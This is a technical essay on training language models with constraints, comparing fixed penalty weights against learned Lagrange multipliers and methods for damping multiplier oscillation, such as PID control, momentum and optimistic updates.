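Their example is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le d$, where $d$ lies between 0 and 1. As $x$ grows, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the solution is the largest $x$ the constraint allows, $x^*=\arcsin d$. With $d=0.5$, $x^*\approx 0.52$ and $\cos x^*\approx 0.87$.

A fixed penalty of weight $w$ replaces the constrained problem with minimizing

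$$P(x)=\cos x + w\sin x$$

The second derivative, $-\cos x - w\sin x$, is negative between the endpoints for every $w\ge 0$, so the curve is concave and its minimum is always at an endpoint. The curve's value is 1 at $x=0$ and $w$ at $x=\pi/2$. If the weight $w$ is below 1, the minimum is at $x=\pi/2$, where the sine is 1 and violates the limit. Raising the weight above 1 moves the minimum to $x=0$, which satisfies the limit but leaves the cosine at its worst value. When $w=1$, both endpoints are minima.

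Using the correct Lagrange multiplier as the penalty weight doesn't help. That weight, $d/\sqrt{1-d^2}$ (about 0.58 when $d=0.5$), makes the slope of $P$ zero at $x^*$, but $P$ is arch-shaped, so the point with zero slope is its maximum. The constrained solution is therefore the worst point on the interval, with $P=1.15$, compared with 1 at one end and 0.58 at the other.

A learned multiplier alone does not solve this problem either. With plain gradient updates, Ramirez and colleagues found that the values oscillated around the solution or stopped at an endpoint, depending on $d$. When they damped the multiplier's updates, they recovered $\arcsin d$ at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. The damping is equivalent to adding a squared penalty on the violation, which can bend the curve upward around the solution. The example therefore supports damped multipliers over fixed weights,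 but gives little support for the basic multiplier update.

### What it costs to find a weight

To show how many training runs tuning can take, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits while keeping at most 50% of its weights active. They started with penalties of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5% and 25.3% of the weights active, and then repeatedly tried a value in between. The next five runs gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5%. They accepted the last result because it was within one percentage point of the limit, so the search took seven training runs. According to earlier work that they cite, a constrained method can solve the same problem in one run.

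The paper adds that overshooting the limit hurts performance, but its results hardly show this. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, including the one with only a quarter of the network's weights active. The experiment does show that tuning a fixed penalty can take several runs. Seven runs of this network take about an hour, at about eight minutes each. Seven full RL runs of a large language model would be a serious expense, although a developer could do some of the search with shorter runs or a smaller model if the penalty weight carried over to the full run.

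Their other experiment uses a linear classifier on 400 points in two classes. The constraint requires the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%, although only half the points belong to that class. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as fixed weights and as dual step sizes. The table shows six of these values.

| Value | Fixed weight: average probability | Fixed weight: accuracy | Learned multiplier: average probability | Learned multiplier: accuracy |
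|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

No fixed weight reached the target, while 15 of the 20 dual step sizes did. The other five were so small that the multiplier had not grown enough by the end of training.

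Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a finer sweep might find a fixed weight between 1 and 2.15 that works. In nearly all their successful runs the learned multiplier settled at 1.83, which suggests searching near that value. A developer could run the learned version once and use the resulting multiplier as a fixed weight in later runs. That would probably work here, since plain updates settled at 1.83, but it would fail on the cosine problem.

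The wide range of step sizes is less likely to carry over to RL. This classifier was trained on all its data at every step, so its measurement of the constraint had no sampling noise. A language model's average output length varies from batch to batch, and a large dual step size passes that noise on to the multiplier. OmniSafe's warning about sensitivity to the step size comes from RL and is probably the better guide.

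### Relaxing a requirement without saying so

The accountability objection to fixed penalties would hold even if tuning them took no effort. Suppose a developer must keep a classifier's fairness gap at zero. To allow a gap of 2%, a developer using a constraint has to change the stated limit, whereas one using a fixed penalty can lower a weight, which looks like ordinary tuning, and then report only accuracy.

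This matters less for nuisance attributes such as length or formatting. Ramirez and colleagues limit their claim to non-negotiable requirements and accept that penalties may suit soft preferences better. Few developers would refuse to release a model because its answers averaged 210 tokens instead of 200, and anyone who sets a target and logs the average length can see whether a fixed penalty missed it. For these attributes, avoiding the work of tuning a penalty is a better reason to learn the multiplier.

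### Why the cosine problem mostly disappears in RL

The cosine example requires a single $x$, but a policy can randomize. Suppose it picks $x=\pi/2$ with probability $p$ and $x=0$ otherwise. The average sine is then $p$ and the average cosine is $1-p$. With $p=0.5$, the policy meets the limit of 0.5 on average, and its average cosine is 0.5, well below the 0.87 of the best single $x$. As $p$ varies, the two averages trace a straight line instead of an arch.

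The duality gap measures the problem described above. For any weight $w$, the minimum of $\cos x + w(\sin x - d)$ is a lower bound on the constrained optimum, and the gap is the difference between that optimum and the highest such bound. In the example with $d=0.5$, the highest bound is 0.5, at $w=1$. The gap is therefore 0.37 when the solution must be a single $x$, and zero when it may be random.

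*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon et al., 2019) proved that this holds for constrained RL in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). For any two policies and any choice of weights, there is a third policy whose expected reward and costs are the weighted averages of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the constraint limits, which makes the duality gap zero.

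Length meets both conditions if responses have a maximum length and the policy can write answers shorter than the limit. No policy can satisfy an equality constraint with a margin, so the natural counterpart for a target is that some policies average above it and others below it.

As Paternain and colleagues note, it follows that fixed weights and constraints yield the same set of best trade-offs. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the theorem to rule out non-convexity as the reason learning with weighted rewards has limitations. The cosine example is therefore much less persuasive once the policy can be any distribution over responses.

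A neural network can't represent every distribution, which leaves a small gap. Paternain and colleagues bound it by a constant times $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. As stated, the bound is no use for undiscounted length, because $1-\gamma$ is then zero, but for responses with a maximum length, that length would presumably replace $1/(1-\gamma)$. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which uses GRPO and learned multipliers to train a model to write database queries, also finds that the gap depends mainly on what the network can represent.

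Paternain and colleagues tested the theorem on an agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they found the exact best policy for each multiplier, the gap vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step per multiplier update, which is closer to how people train language models, the gap shrank more slowly. With very coarse policies, the agent failed to learn a successful route.

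*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the gap also reappears if the environment is uncertain and the policy has to prepare for the worst case. This hardly matters for text generation, where the next state is just the text so far plus one token. A more relevant concern is that the problem can still be non-convex in the network's parameters, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out. Training can then get stuck short of the optimum, whether the weight is fixed or learned.

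### With a KL term, the right fixed weight is enough

With zero duality gap, the best weight gives the right value of the objective, but training with that weight may still give a policy that violates the constraint. Adding a KL term rules this out. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in the policy's probabilities, and the KL divergence is strictly convex in them, so the reward minus the KL term is strictly concave and each weight has exactly one best policy. At the best weight, that policy is the constrained optimum, so it meets the constraint.

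Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this to find the weight before training starts. In the notation used here, the right multiplier is the one that minimizes

$$D(m)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-m\,(c(x,y)-d)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The formula involves only the reference policy, so a developer can sample responses once, score them and solve for $m$ without training anything. In the 200-token example, the formula becomes $0.4+12{,}500\,(0.002-m)^2$, which is lowest at $m=0.002$, as expected. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses the same reduction to a search over a single number.

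Huang and colleagues tested their method on a 7-billion-parameter model, constraining a learned safety score. They used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts to predict how much each of eight fixed weights would change the average score, and then trained a model with each weight. The predicted changes ranged from −1.42 to 5.39. Six fell within the 95% confidence interval of the measured change, and the other two were slightly too low. These results suggest that developers can calculate a fixed weight that comes close to a target.

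However, they trained on preference pairs built from the weighted score and did not use PPO or GRPO. The prediction assumes that training reaches the optimum of the regularized problem, but an RL run may stop before then. The formula also gets harder to estimate as $\beta$ shrinks, because it weights each sampled response by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$. When $\beta$ is small, a few high-scoring responses dominate the average, and the reference policy may never have produced the kind of response that the trained policy will write.

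A small $\beta$ also makes any error in the weight cause a larger miss. In the 200-token example, the average length misses the target by 2,500 times the error in the weight, divided by $\beta$. If the developer sets the weight at 0.0019 instead of 0.002, answers average 202.5 tokens at $\beta=0.1$ but 225 at $\beta=0.01$.

### When the right weight changes

A weight calculated before training is right for one reward and one set of prompts. Suppose that partway through the run, the reward per extra token in the 200-token example doubles from 0.002 to 0.004, perhaps because the developer brings in a new reward model or harder questions. The penalty stays at 0.002, so half of the new slope is unopposed:

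$$\text{mean length}=200+\frac{2500\,(0.004-0.002)}{0.1}=250$$

The drift is the same as under the original reward with no penalty. If the reward per token fell to zero instead, the same penalty would shorten answers to 150 tokens. A learned multiplier would correct for the doubling in about ten updates, as it did for the original drift, and settle at 0.004.

A learned multiplier still lags behind when the reward per token keeps changing. If that reward rose by 0.0001 at every update, the multiplier would have to rise by the same amount each time, which at this step size happens only when answers are 10 tokens too long. So the length error would settle at about 10 tokens. With a fixed penalty weight, the error would grow by 2.5 tokens per update for as long as the reward per token kept rising.

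Real runs change in this way. Tang and colleagues switched loss functions partway through a run to limit output length, which is the kind of adjustment a multiplier makes, but done by hand.

### Without a KL term, knowing the weight may not be enough

Without a KL term, a penalty fixed at the right weight can leave many policies tied for best, and some of them miss the target. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári explains why this must happen whenever only a randomized policy solves the constrained problem. Fixing the multiplier leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, which has at least one deterministic optimal policy, and that policy misses the target.

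He illustrates this with one state and two actions. The policy chooses the first action with probability $x$ and pays 1 each time it does, but it must choose that action at least half the time. The best policy is $x=1/2$. For a multiplier $m$, the quantity to minimize is

$$L(x,m)=x+m\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-x\right)$$

The best response is never to choose the first action when $m<1$ and always to choose it when $m>1$. At $m=1$ the value is 1/2 for every $x$, so a policy that never chooses the first action counts as optimal even though it violates the constraint.

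In his simulation, when the policy's step sizes shrank faster than the multiplier's, the multiplier kept moving and brought $x$ to 1/2, though slowly and with oscillations. With the step sizes swapped, the multiplier converged but the policy kept swinging between 0 and 1. He notes that nearly all papers on two-speed learning in CMDPs make the multiplier the slower of the two.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reaches a related conclusion for a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs. It shows that a stationary reward function, one that stays the same over time, cannot in general express the goals of these problems. A fixed penalty is part of a stationary reward, whereas the reward keeps changing as a multiplier is updated.

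Rewarding randomness is another way to restore a single best policy. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) does this by adding an entropy term to the Lagrangian, which has much the same effect as a KL term. The regularized problem has a slightly different optimum from the original, so the method also needs bounds on how much reward is lost.

### Where a fixed weight is good enough

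Fixed weights remain popular for good reasons. The developer keeps a single objective and the usual training code, with no second learning process that could go wrong. Ramirez and colleagues accept that moderate tuning often gives adequate results, and that a Lagrangian method may need damping, which adds more settings. They also acknowledge that meeting a constraint on training data doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data, though this is also true of a fixed penalty.

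A fixed weight sufficed in *Magistral*. Mistral gave a bonus of only 0.1 for language consistency, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer, yet the policy could follow the user's language even when that language was not in the training set.

The bonus probably sufficed because Mistral wanted an extreme value, 100% consistency. Once nearly every response is in one language, a larger bonus has almost nothing left to change, so a wide range of weights should give the same result. Mistral had also dropped the KL term, and without it a fixed weight tends to push an attribute all the way to one end. That helps here, though it would be a fault if the target were 200 tokens. The bonus was also only 0.1, less than the policy would lose by giving up a correct answer to get it.

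Mistral used a different method for an attribute with an intermediate target. It kept the entropy of the responses, a measure of their randomness, roughly stable by adjusting a clipping threshold that limits how far one update can raise the probability of an unlikely token. Mistral moved this threshold between 0.26 and 0.28 during training and found that careful tuning was crucial. The threshold is not a penalty weight, but the need to keep adjusting it suggests that no single value would have held entropy steady for the whole run.

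### Unstable training or a missed target

Developers who call fixed penalties unstable may mean that training diverges or oscillates. They may also mean that training runs smoothly but the attribute ends up far from its target, or changes a lot when the penalty weight changes slightly.

Most of the evidence here shows missed targets rather than failed training. All seven digit classifiers reached almost perfect training accuracy, but six had the wrong number of active weights. In the 70% experiment, a penalty weight of 4.6 produced a nearly useless classifier, but only because the penalty outweighed accuracy. The closest result to a training failure is in Singhal and colleagues' PPO runs, where reward did not rise on two of three datasets under a length penalty, though the penalty may have been too strong. Direct comparisons on language models are better evidence on this point than small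 classifiers. One example is the comparison of constant and adaptive penalties for LEASH, a method that holds responses to a token budget.

Learned multipliers are more prone to instability in the ordinary sense. Plain updates oscillated in the cosine example and, with a slow multiplier, in Szepesvári's simulation. Huang and colleagues describe primal-dual training of language models as computationally demanding and often unstable, so they calculate the weight in advance. Ramirez and colleagues favor constraints, but they also name oscillation and noisy estimates of the violation as the main reasons these methods still need tuning.

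## Why the multiplier oscillates and how to damp it

Each update adds a fraction of the current error to the multiplier, so the multiplier equals its starting value plus a scaled sum of past errors. If answers are too long for twenty steps, the multiplier rises at every step and peaks just as the average length returns to the target. The penalty is then too strong, and answers keep getting shorter. The multiplier starts to fall only once they are too short, and by the time it has fallen enough to stop the shortening, they are much too short. It keeps falling until the average length returns to the target, and the penalty is then too weak to stop answers from becoming too long again.

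Oscillation is common in practice. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) tried the plain update on simulated robot tasks and saw swings or slow-settling overshoot in most of them.

### A small example

Let $e$ be the length error in tokens and $u$ the amount by which the multiplier exceeds its correct value. Choose the units so that an excess of 1 shortens the average answer by 1 token per training step. With a dual step size of 0.1, one step is

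$$e' = e-u,\qquad u' = u+0.1\,e$$

The table starts with answers 10 tokens too long and the multiplier at its correct value. The last column shows the error under a modified rule, explained below.

| Step | Length error | Multiplier excess | Length error with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | −2.6 |
| 10 | −16.1 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| 15 | −2.4 | −6.4 | 0.0 |
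| 20 | 25.6 | −1.3 | 0.1 |

At step 5 the answer length is almost on target, but the multiplier is close to its peak, and at step 10 the answers are 16 tokens too short. By step 20 the error is 2.5 times its starting value.

Every step multiplies the pair $(e,u)$ by the same matrix, so the matrix's eigenvalues determine how the pair behaves in the long run. They solve $(1-z)^2+0.1=0$, which gives $z=1\pm 0.316i$. Because the eigenvalues are complex, the pair rotates by about 17.5 degrees a step and completes a cycle in about 20 steps. Their modulus is $\sqrt{1.1}\approx 1.049$, so the swings grow by about 5% a step. In a real run, clipped policy updates and the limited range of possible lengths would eventually stop the growth, but the swings might continue.

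Adding half the current error to the multiplier that the policy update uses makes its excess $u+0.5e$. The running sum $u$ evolves as before, but the error now follows $e'=0.5e-u$. The modulus drops to $\sqrt{0.6}\approx 0.775$, so the swings shrink by 22% at each step. The length overshoots once, by 2.7 tokens, and then settles.

The proportional term can be too large. In this example, a coefficient above about 0.63 removes the oscillation but makes the error return to zero more slowly. Above 2.05, the correction is so strong that training diverges.

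### An oscillator with friction

John Platt and Alan Barr worked out the general equation in 1988, and Stooke and colleagues build on it. Let $x$ be the model's parameters, $f$ the loss (the reward with its sign flipped) and $g$ the attribute minus its target. In continuous time, with $\alpha$ as the multiplier's learning rate, the two updates are

$$\dot x=-\nabla f-m\nabla g,\qquad \dot m=\alpha g$$

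Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot x+A\dot x+\alpha\, g\,\nabla g=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2 f+m\nabla^2 g$$

where $\nabla^2$ denotes the matrix of second derivatives. A weight on a spring obeys an equation of the same form. The last term is the spring, which pulls harder the further the attribute is from its target, and the damping matrix $A$ supplies the friction. Platt and Barr showed that if $A$ is positive definite, meaning that there is friction in every direction, the system converges to a point that satisfies the constraint. It may still oscillate on the way there.

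For length, the friction can come from the KL term. If training changes only the mean length $x$ in the 200-token example, the reward and the constraint are both linear in $x$, so their second derivatives are zero. The KL penalty is $\beta(x-200)^2/5000$. Its second derivative, $\beta/2500$, is the only source of friction, so a run without a KL term has none.

The same effect appears in the recurrence. If the KL pull removes a fraction $\kappa$ of the error at each step, the error follows $e'=(1-\kappa)e-u$. This is the equation for a proportional term of size $\kappa$, so a pull of 0.5 again gives a modulus of 0.775. The pull has to exceed the dual step size, here 0.1, for the swings to shrink. With a pull of 0.05, the modulus is 1.025 and they still grow. However, raising $\beta$ just to steady the length would also make the KL term hold back every other change to the policy more strongly.

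The plain update is a form of integral control, in which the controller's output is proportional to the accumulated error. Accumulating a cosine wave gives a sine wave, so when the error oscillates, the multiplier lags it by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. Stooke and colleagues found this lag between the cost and the multiplier for a four-legged robot. If training logs show the multiplier peaking each time the attribute crosses its target, the multiplier is probably causing the swings.

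### Changing the order and speed of the updates

The remedy that takes the least compute is to update the multiplier before the policy. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) uses this order throughout and cites earlier proofs that alternating updates stay bounded on simple two-player games where simultaneous updates diverge. With this order, the policy in the recurrence uses $u+0.1e$ instead of $u$, and the modulus is exactly 1, so the swings neither grow nor shrink. Any KL pull, however weak, then makes them die out. In the training step set out earlier, the change means doing steps 6 and 7 before step 3, which requires no extra sampling.

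Slowing the multiplier down is the standard advice, and many convergence proofs depend on it, but in this recurrence it damps the swings only if there is a KL pull. Without one, the modulus is $\sqrt{1+\eta}$, which exceeds 1 for every positive dual step size $\eta$, so smaller steps only make the swings grow more slowly. With a KL pull, the swings shrink when $\eta$ is below $\kappa$.

Smaller steps also make the early swings larger. If the multiplier starts wrong by $U$, the length error reaches roughly $U/\sqrt{\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $U=3$, that is about 9 tokens at a step size of 0.1 and 30 tokens at 0.01. The cycle also lengthens from 20 steps to 63.

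The robot experiments are consistent with this. When Stooke and colleagues raised the multiplier's learning rate, the swings became smaller and faster and eventually disappeared. But the agents also earned less reward, because a fast multiplier jumped between its extremes and left little time for learning the task. A developer therefore can't rely on this learning rate alone, since setting it low allows large errors and setting it high can disrupt training.

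### PID control

Stooke and colleagues' solution is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering. For an upper limit, the rule is

$$\Delta=J_C-d,\qquad I\leftarrow\max(0,\,I+\Delta)$$

$$m=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\max(0,\,J_C-J_C^{\text{prev}})\big)$$

The integral term $K_I I$ is the ordinary multiplier. The proportional term responds to the current error, and the derivative term responds when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero recovers the plain update. To correct deviations both above and below a target, a developer would remove all the clips at zero, including the one on the derivative.

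In the equation above, the proportional term adds $b\,\nabla g\nabla g^{\top}$ to the damping matrix, where $b$ is the term's strength. This addition is never negative, and it damps movement only in the direction that changes the attribute, whereas a KL term also damps movement in other directions.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. On one of the harder tasks, a proportional gain of 1 removed the cost swings at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. On another, gains of 0.25 and 1 reduced most swings to the level of the noise when the integral gain was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high when it was below 0.1, which leaves a usable range of about three orders of magnitude. On all four tasks where they measured total violations, adding the proportional term reduced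 them over a wide range of integral gains. A derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

The right gains depend on the scale of the reward. If the reward is ten times larger, the correct multiplier and all the gains must be ten times larger too. Stooke and colleagues avoid this dependence by rescaling the cost's gradient to the same size as the reward's. With this correction, learning curves were nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

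Noise is a bigger worry for language models. If the batch average has a standard error of 6 tokens, a proportional coefficient of 0.5 randomly moves the multiplier by about 3 units at each step, while the integral term moves it by only 0.6. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional term using a moving average with 95% of the weight on its old value. But smoothing also delays the response. In the recurrence, a moving average with 50% of the weight on the old value raises the modulus from 0.775 to 0.835, which still damps the oscillation well. A 95% weight raises it to 1.044, which removes nearly all the damping. The averaging window has to be short compared with the cycle, which was presumably much longer than 20 updates in their robot tasks.

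PID control does not always suffice. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, tried it in an algorithm that also learns from old experience, and the oscillation persisted. They replaced the running sum with a weighted average of past errors:

$$I\leftarrow I+w\,(\Delta-I)$$

This prevents large early violations from piling up, but it is a poor choice for holding a target. An average of past errors goes to zero when the errors do, so the multiplier can stay at a useful value only if some error remains. In the 200-token example with $\beta=0.1$, if the proportional and integral gains add up to 0.0001 per token, answers would settle about 14 tokens above the target. (In the paper's pseudocode, an extra clip means that the average can rise but never fall, which is a different rule again.)

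*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a more elaborate controller that treats everything that moves the cost as a disturbance to estimate and cancel. PID control and the plain update are special cases of it. The paper reports less oscillation than with either, though so far only in simulated environments.

### Why momentum makes the swings worse

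Deep-learning code usually updates parameters with momentum, which keeps part of the previous update's direction. Using the same optimizer for the multiplier is tempting, but Sohrabi and colleagues show why it backfires. Their own rule, νPI, is a proportional-integral controller with a moving average $\xi$ of the error:

$$\xi_t=\nu\,\xi_{t-1}+(1-\nu)\,e_t$$

$$m_{t+1}=m_t+\kappa_i\,e_t+\kappa_p\,(\xi_t-\xi_{t-1})$$

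With $\nu=0$, $\kappa_i=0.1$, $\kappa_p=0.5$ and a previous error of 10 tokens, a current error of 9 raises the multiplier by 0.4, whereas the plain update would raise it by 0.9. If the current error is 8, the multiplier falls by 0.2 even though answers are still too long. This early fall prevents the overshoot.

Sohrabi and colleagues prove that ordinary momentum is a special case of this rule. For a step size $\eta$ and a momentum coefficient $b$, the proportional gain is

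$$\kappa_p=-\frac{\eta\, b}{(1-b)^2}$$

This is negative whenever the momentum is positive, so momentum removes damping. With momentum, the multiplier rises fastest when the error is already shrinking. If the recurrence has a momentum of 0.9 and its step size is cut to 0.01, an error has the same total effect on the multiplier as before, but the swings grow by almost 9% a step instead of 5%.

In their clearest experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 while limiting each constrained layer to 30% of its weights. The table gives averages over five runs.

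| Multiplier update | Test accuracy | Layer densities relative to the 30% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.1% | 27.8 to 5.2 points below |
| Momentum of 0.3 | 82.5% | 26.3 to 2.3 points below |
| Momentum of −0.5 | 83.6% | 26.5 to 7.9 points below |
| Plain, reset to zero once the limit is met | 85.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 points above |
| νPI with $\kappa_p=8$ | 86.2% | 1.7 points below to 0.1 above |

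Plain updates satisfied every limit but removed far more of the network than necessary, and accuracy fell. νPI kept every layer within two points of the limit with a single setting. Resetting the multiplier worked nearly as well here, but it makes no sense for a two-sided target, where the correct multiplier is usually not zero. Noise can also trigger an unneeded reset.

The differences were smaller in the other experiments. In a fairness task with ten constraints, the worst violation was about 1.7% with both plain updates and νPI. νPI reached that level sooner and had higher training accuracy, 92.4% against 89%, but only with heavy smoothing ($\nu=0.99$). Without smoothing, the proportional term amplified the noise and made training unstable. In a small classification problem, only νPI found the correct multipliers, but every method that did not diverge classified all the data correctly,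 so a multiplier that doesn't settle is not always harmful.

### Quadratic penalties and bounds

The augmented Lagrangian, which dates from 1969, adds $\tfrac{c}{2}g^2$ to the loss. The gradient of this term is $c\,g\,\nabla g$, so the policy update weights $\nabla g$ by $m+c\,g$, the multiplier plus a proportional term. Ramirez and colleagues' damping in the cosine problem works this way.

For a two-sided target with matching gains and starting values, proportional-integral control and the quadratic penalty produce the same policy updates, so a developer can choose whichever is easier to code. Stooke and colleagues argue that their proportional-integral controller is better because the quadratic penalty adds a term, $c\,g\,\nabla^2 g$, to the damping matrix, and this term can reduce the friction. But under proportional-integral control, $m$ includes the proportional part, so $m\nabla^2 g$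 already contains the same term.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation as a widely recognized problem even with one multiplier, and finds it worse when a neural network outputs a separate multiplier for each state. This is partly because the network generalizes, so a high penalty in a dangerous state spreads to nearby safe states. The paper stabilizes the network with an augmented Lagrangian. A network that supplied multipliers for a different length target on each prompt would probably have the same problem.

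Bounding the multiplier limits how far it can swing but does not damp its oscillations within the bounds. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule for choosing the upper bound. It sweeps fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and picks the largest value up to which the average return stays above 75% of the return without a penalty. The bounds ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments, and the multiplier peaked on average at 25% to 46% of its bound. The sweep takes little compute there because the agents are already trained and adapt without changing their weights. For a language model in training, each value would need its own run.

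### Average and last iterates

Theorems about primal-dual training often guarantee less than they seem to. Under ideal conditions, plain gradient updates guarantee that the average of all the policies from the run approaches the constrained optimum (average-iterate convergence), but not that the final policy does (last-iterate convergence).

The difference matters because a developer usually deploys one checkpoint. If the mean length swings evenly between 180 and 220 tokens, the average over the run is 200, but the final checkpoint can be 20 tokens too long or too short. Averaging the checkpoints' weights is not equivalent to averaging their policies, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) show this on a two-state problem, where averaging worked when they stored the policy as a table but failed when they used a network.

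A developer could instead pick a checkpoint where the length crosses its target, which happens twice per cycle. This may be good enough with one attribute, but several attributes are unlikely to cross their targets at the same checkpoint.

Oscillation is also easy to miss in published plots. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curve looked stable when averaged over several runs, but a single run switched between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

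Their remedy is optimistic updating, which replaces each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. For the multiplier, this gives

$$m_{t+1}=m_t+\eta\,(2e_t-e_{t-1})$$

Optimism on one side is not enough in general. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that on some problems an optimistic player and an ordinary one never settle. The recurrence behaves the same way, with a modulus of 1.006 when only the multiplier is optimistic and 0.942 when the policy is optimistic as well.

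In most reinforcement-learning problems, the policy's optimistic update requires a copy of the previous value network. When a language model's reward and attribute both come from the finished response, the update only requires replacing $m_t$ in the combined score with $2m_t-m_{t-1}$.

On five control tasks chosen because they make ordinary agents oscillate, ReLOAD scored higher on average than both PID control and a fixed weight set to the average learned multiplier. The score was task reward minus a weighted penalty for violations, so it does not measure how close each agent came to its limit. The convergence proof covers an idealized convex version of the method, not the version with neural networks.

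### Solving the policy problem first

The swings depend on the policy lagging behind the multiplier. In the earlier 200-token example there was no lag, because the policy reached its optimum before each multiplier update, and the length approached 200 without overshooting. With $\beta=0.1$, an excess of $u$ in the multiplier then shortens answers by $25{,}000\,u$ tokens, so

$$u'=(1-25{,}000\,\eta)\,u$$

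A dual step size of 0.00001 removes a quarter of the error with each update. Above 0.00004 the length overshoots, and above 0.00008 training diverges. These thresholds shrink in proportion to $\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$, a step size of 0.00001 would make training diverge, so the developer still has to choose the step size carefully even after solving the policy problem fully.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, maximize the Lagrangian over the language model's policy before each multiplier update. They report that the usual alternating methods often fail to converge, and that methods that calculate the multiplier once in advance, such as Huang and colleagues' formula, miss the best policy the network can represent. They prove that their method's result is close to the constrained optimum, with a gap that depends on what the model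 can represent. The drawback is that every multiplier update requires a round of policy training.

### How sensitive the methods are in practice

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did 2,480 training runs on eight simulated robot tasks. For each task, they tried 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10 to find the best one for a given cost limit. They then compared that multiplier with plain updates and proportional-integral control, at two limits per task and with ten runs each. They conclude that no method is consistently best.

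They count a method as successful if it stays below the limit with a high return. For holding an attribute at a target, distance from the limit in either direction is a better measure. Plain updates did best by that measure, with an average cost within 25% of the limit in all 16 settings, compared with 11 for proportional-integral control and 7 for the fixed multiplier. On one task with a limit of 25, the supposedly optimal fixed multiplier gave an average cost of 4.75.

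This supports learned multipliers over fixed ones but provides little evidence about damping. Spoor and colleagues set both controller gains to 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. Stooke and colleagues also divided costs by ten, but even after adjusting for that, Spoor and colleagues' proportional term was hundreds of times weaker. Through that term, a cost 20 units over the limit would have changed the multiplier, which started at 1, by 0.002. The reported costs are also averages over ten runs and the last 5% of training, which can hide swings within a run.

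### Tests on language models

Most of these remedies come from robot simulations and small classifiers. Researchers have used proportional-integral control to keep entropy steady in language models, but the papers here do not test PID control, νPI or the augmented Lagrangian on the length or style of a language model's output.

Optimistic updates have had one such test, in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026). The test uses a toy model with one prompt and two possible responses. The reward favors the first response, and the constraint limits its probability to 30%. The reference policy already chooses it 30% of the time, so the task is to leave the policy as it is, as with a nuisance attribute. Plain updates oscillated without converging despite a KL weight of 0.05, while optimistic updates reached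 the optimum.

The multiplier oscillated because the KL weight $\beta$ was too small for the dual step size. Near the optimum, simultaneous updates settle only if $\beta$ exceeds the dual step size times the variance of the choice, a product of $0.6\times 0.3\times 0.7\approx 0.13$. By the same calculation, if the policy and the multiplier had been updated in turn, the oscillations would have died out at any positive KL weight, though slowly.

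For the full-scale test, Li and colleagues used PPO to train Alpaca-7B to be more helpful under a limit on harmfulness. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make plain updates unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher than the plain version on both helpfulness and safety. This shows that optimistic updates can work at step sizes where plain updates fail, but not that they beat plain updates with smaller steps.

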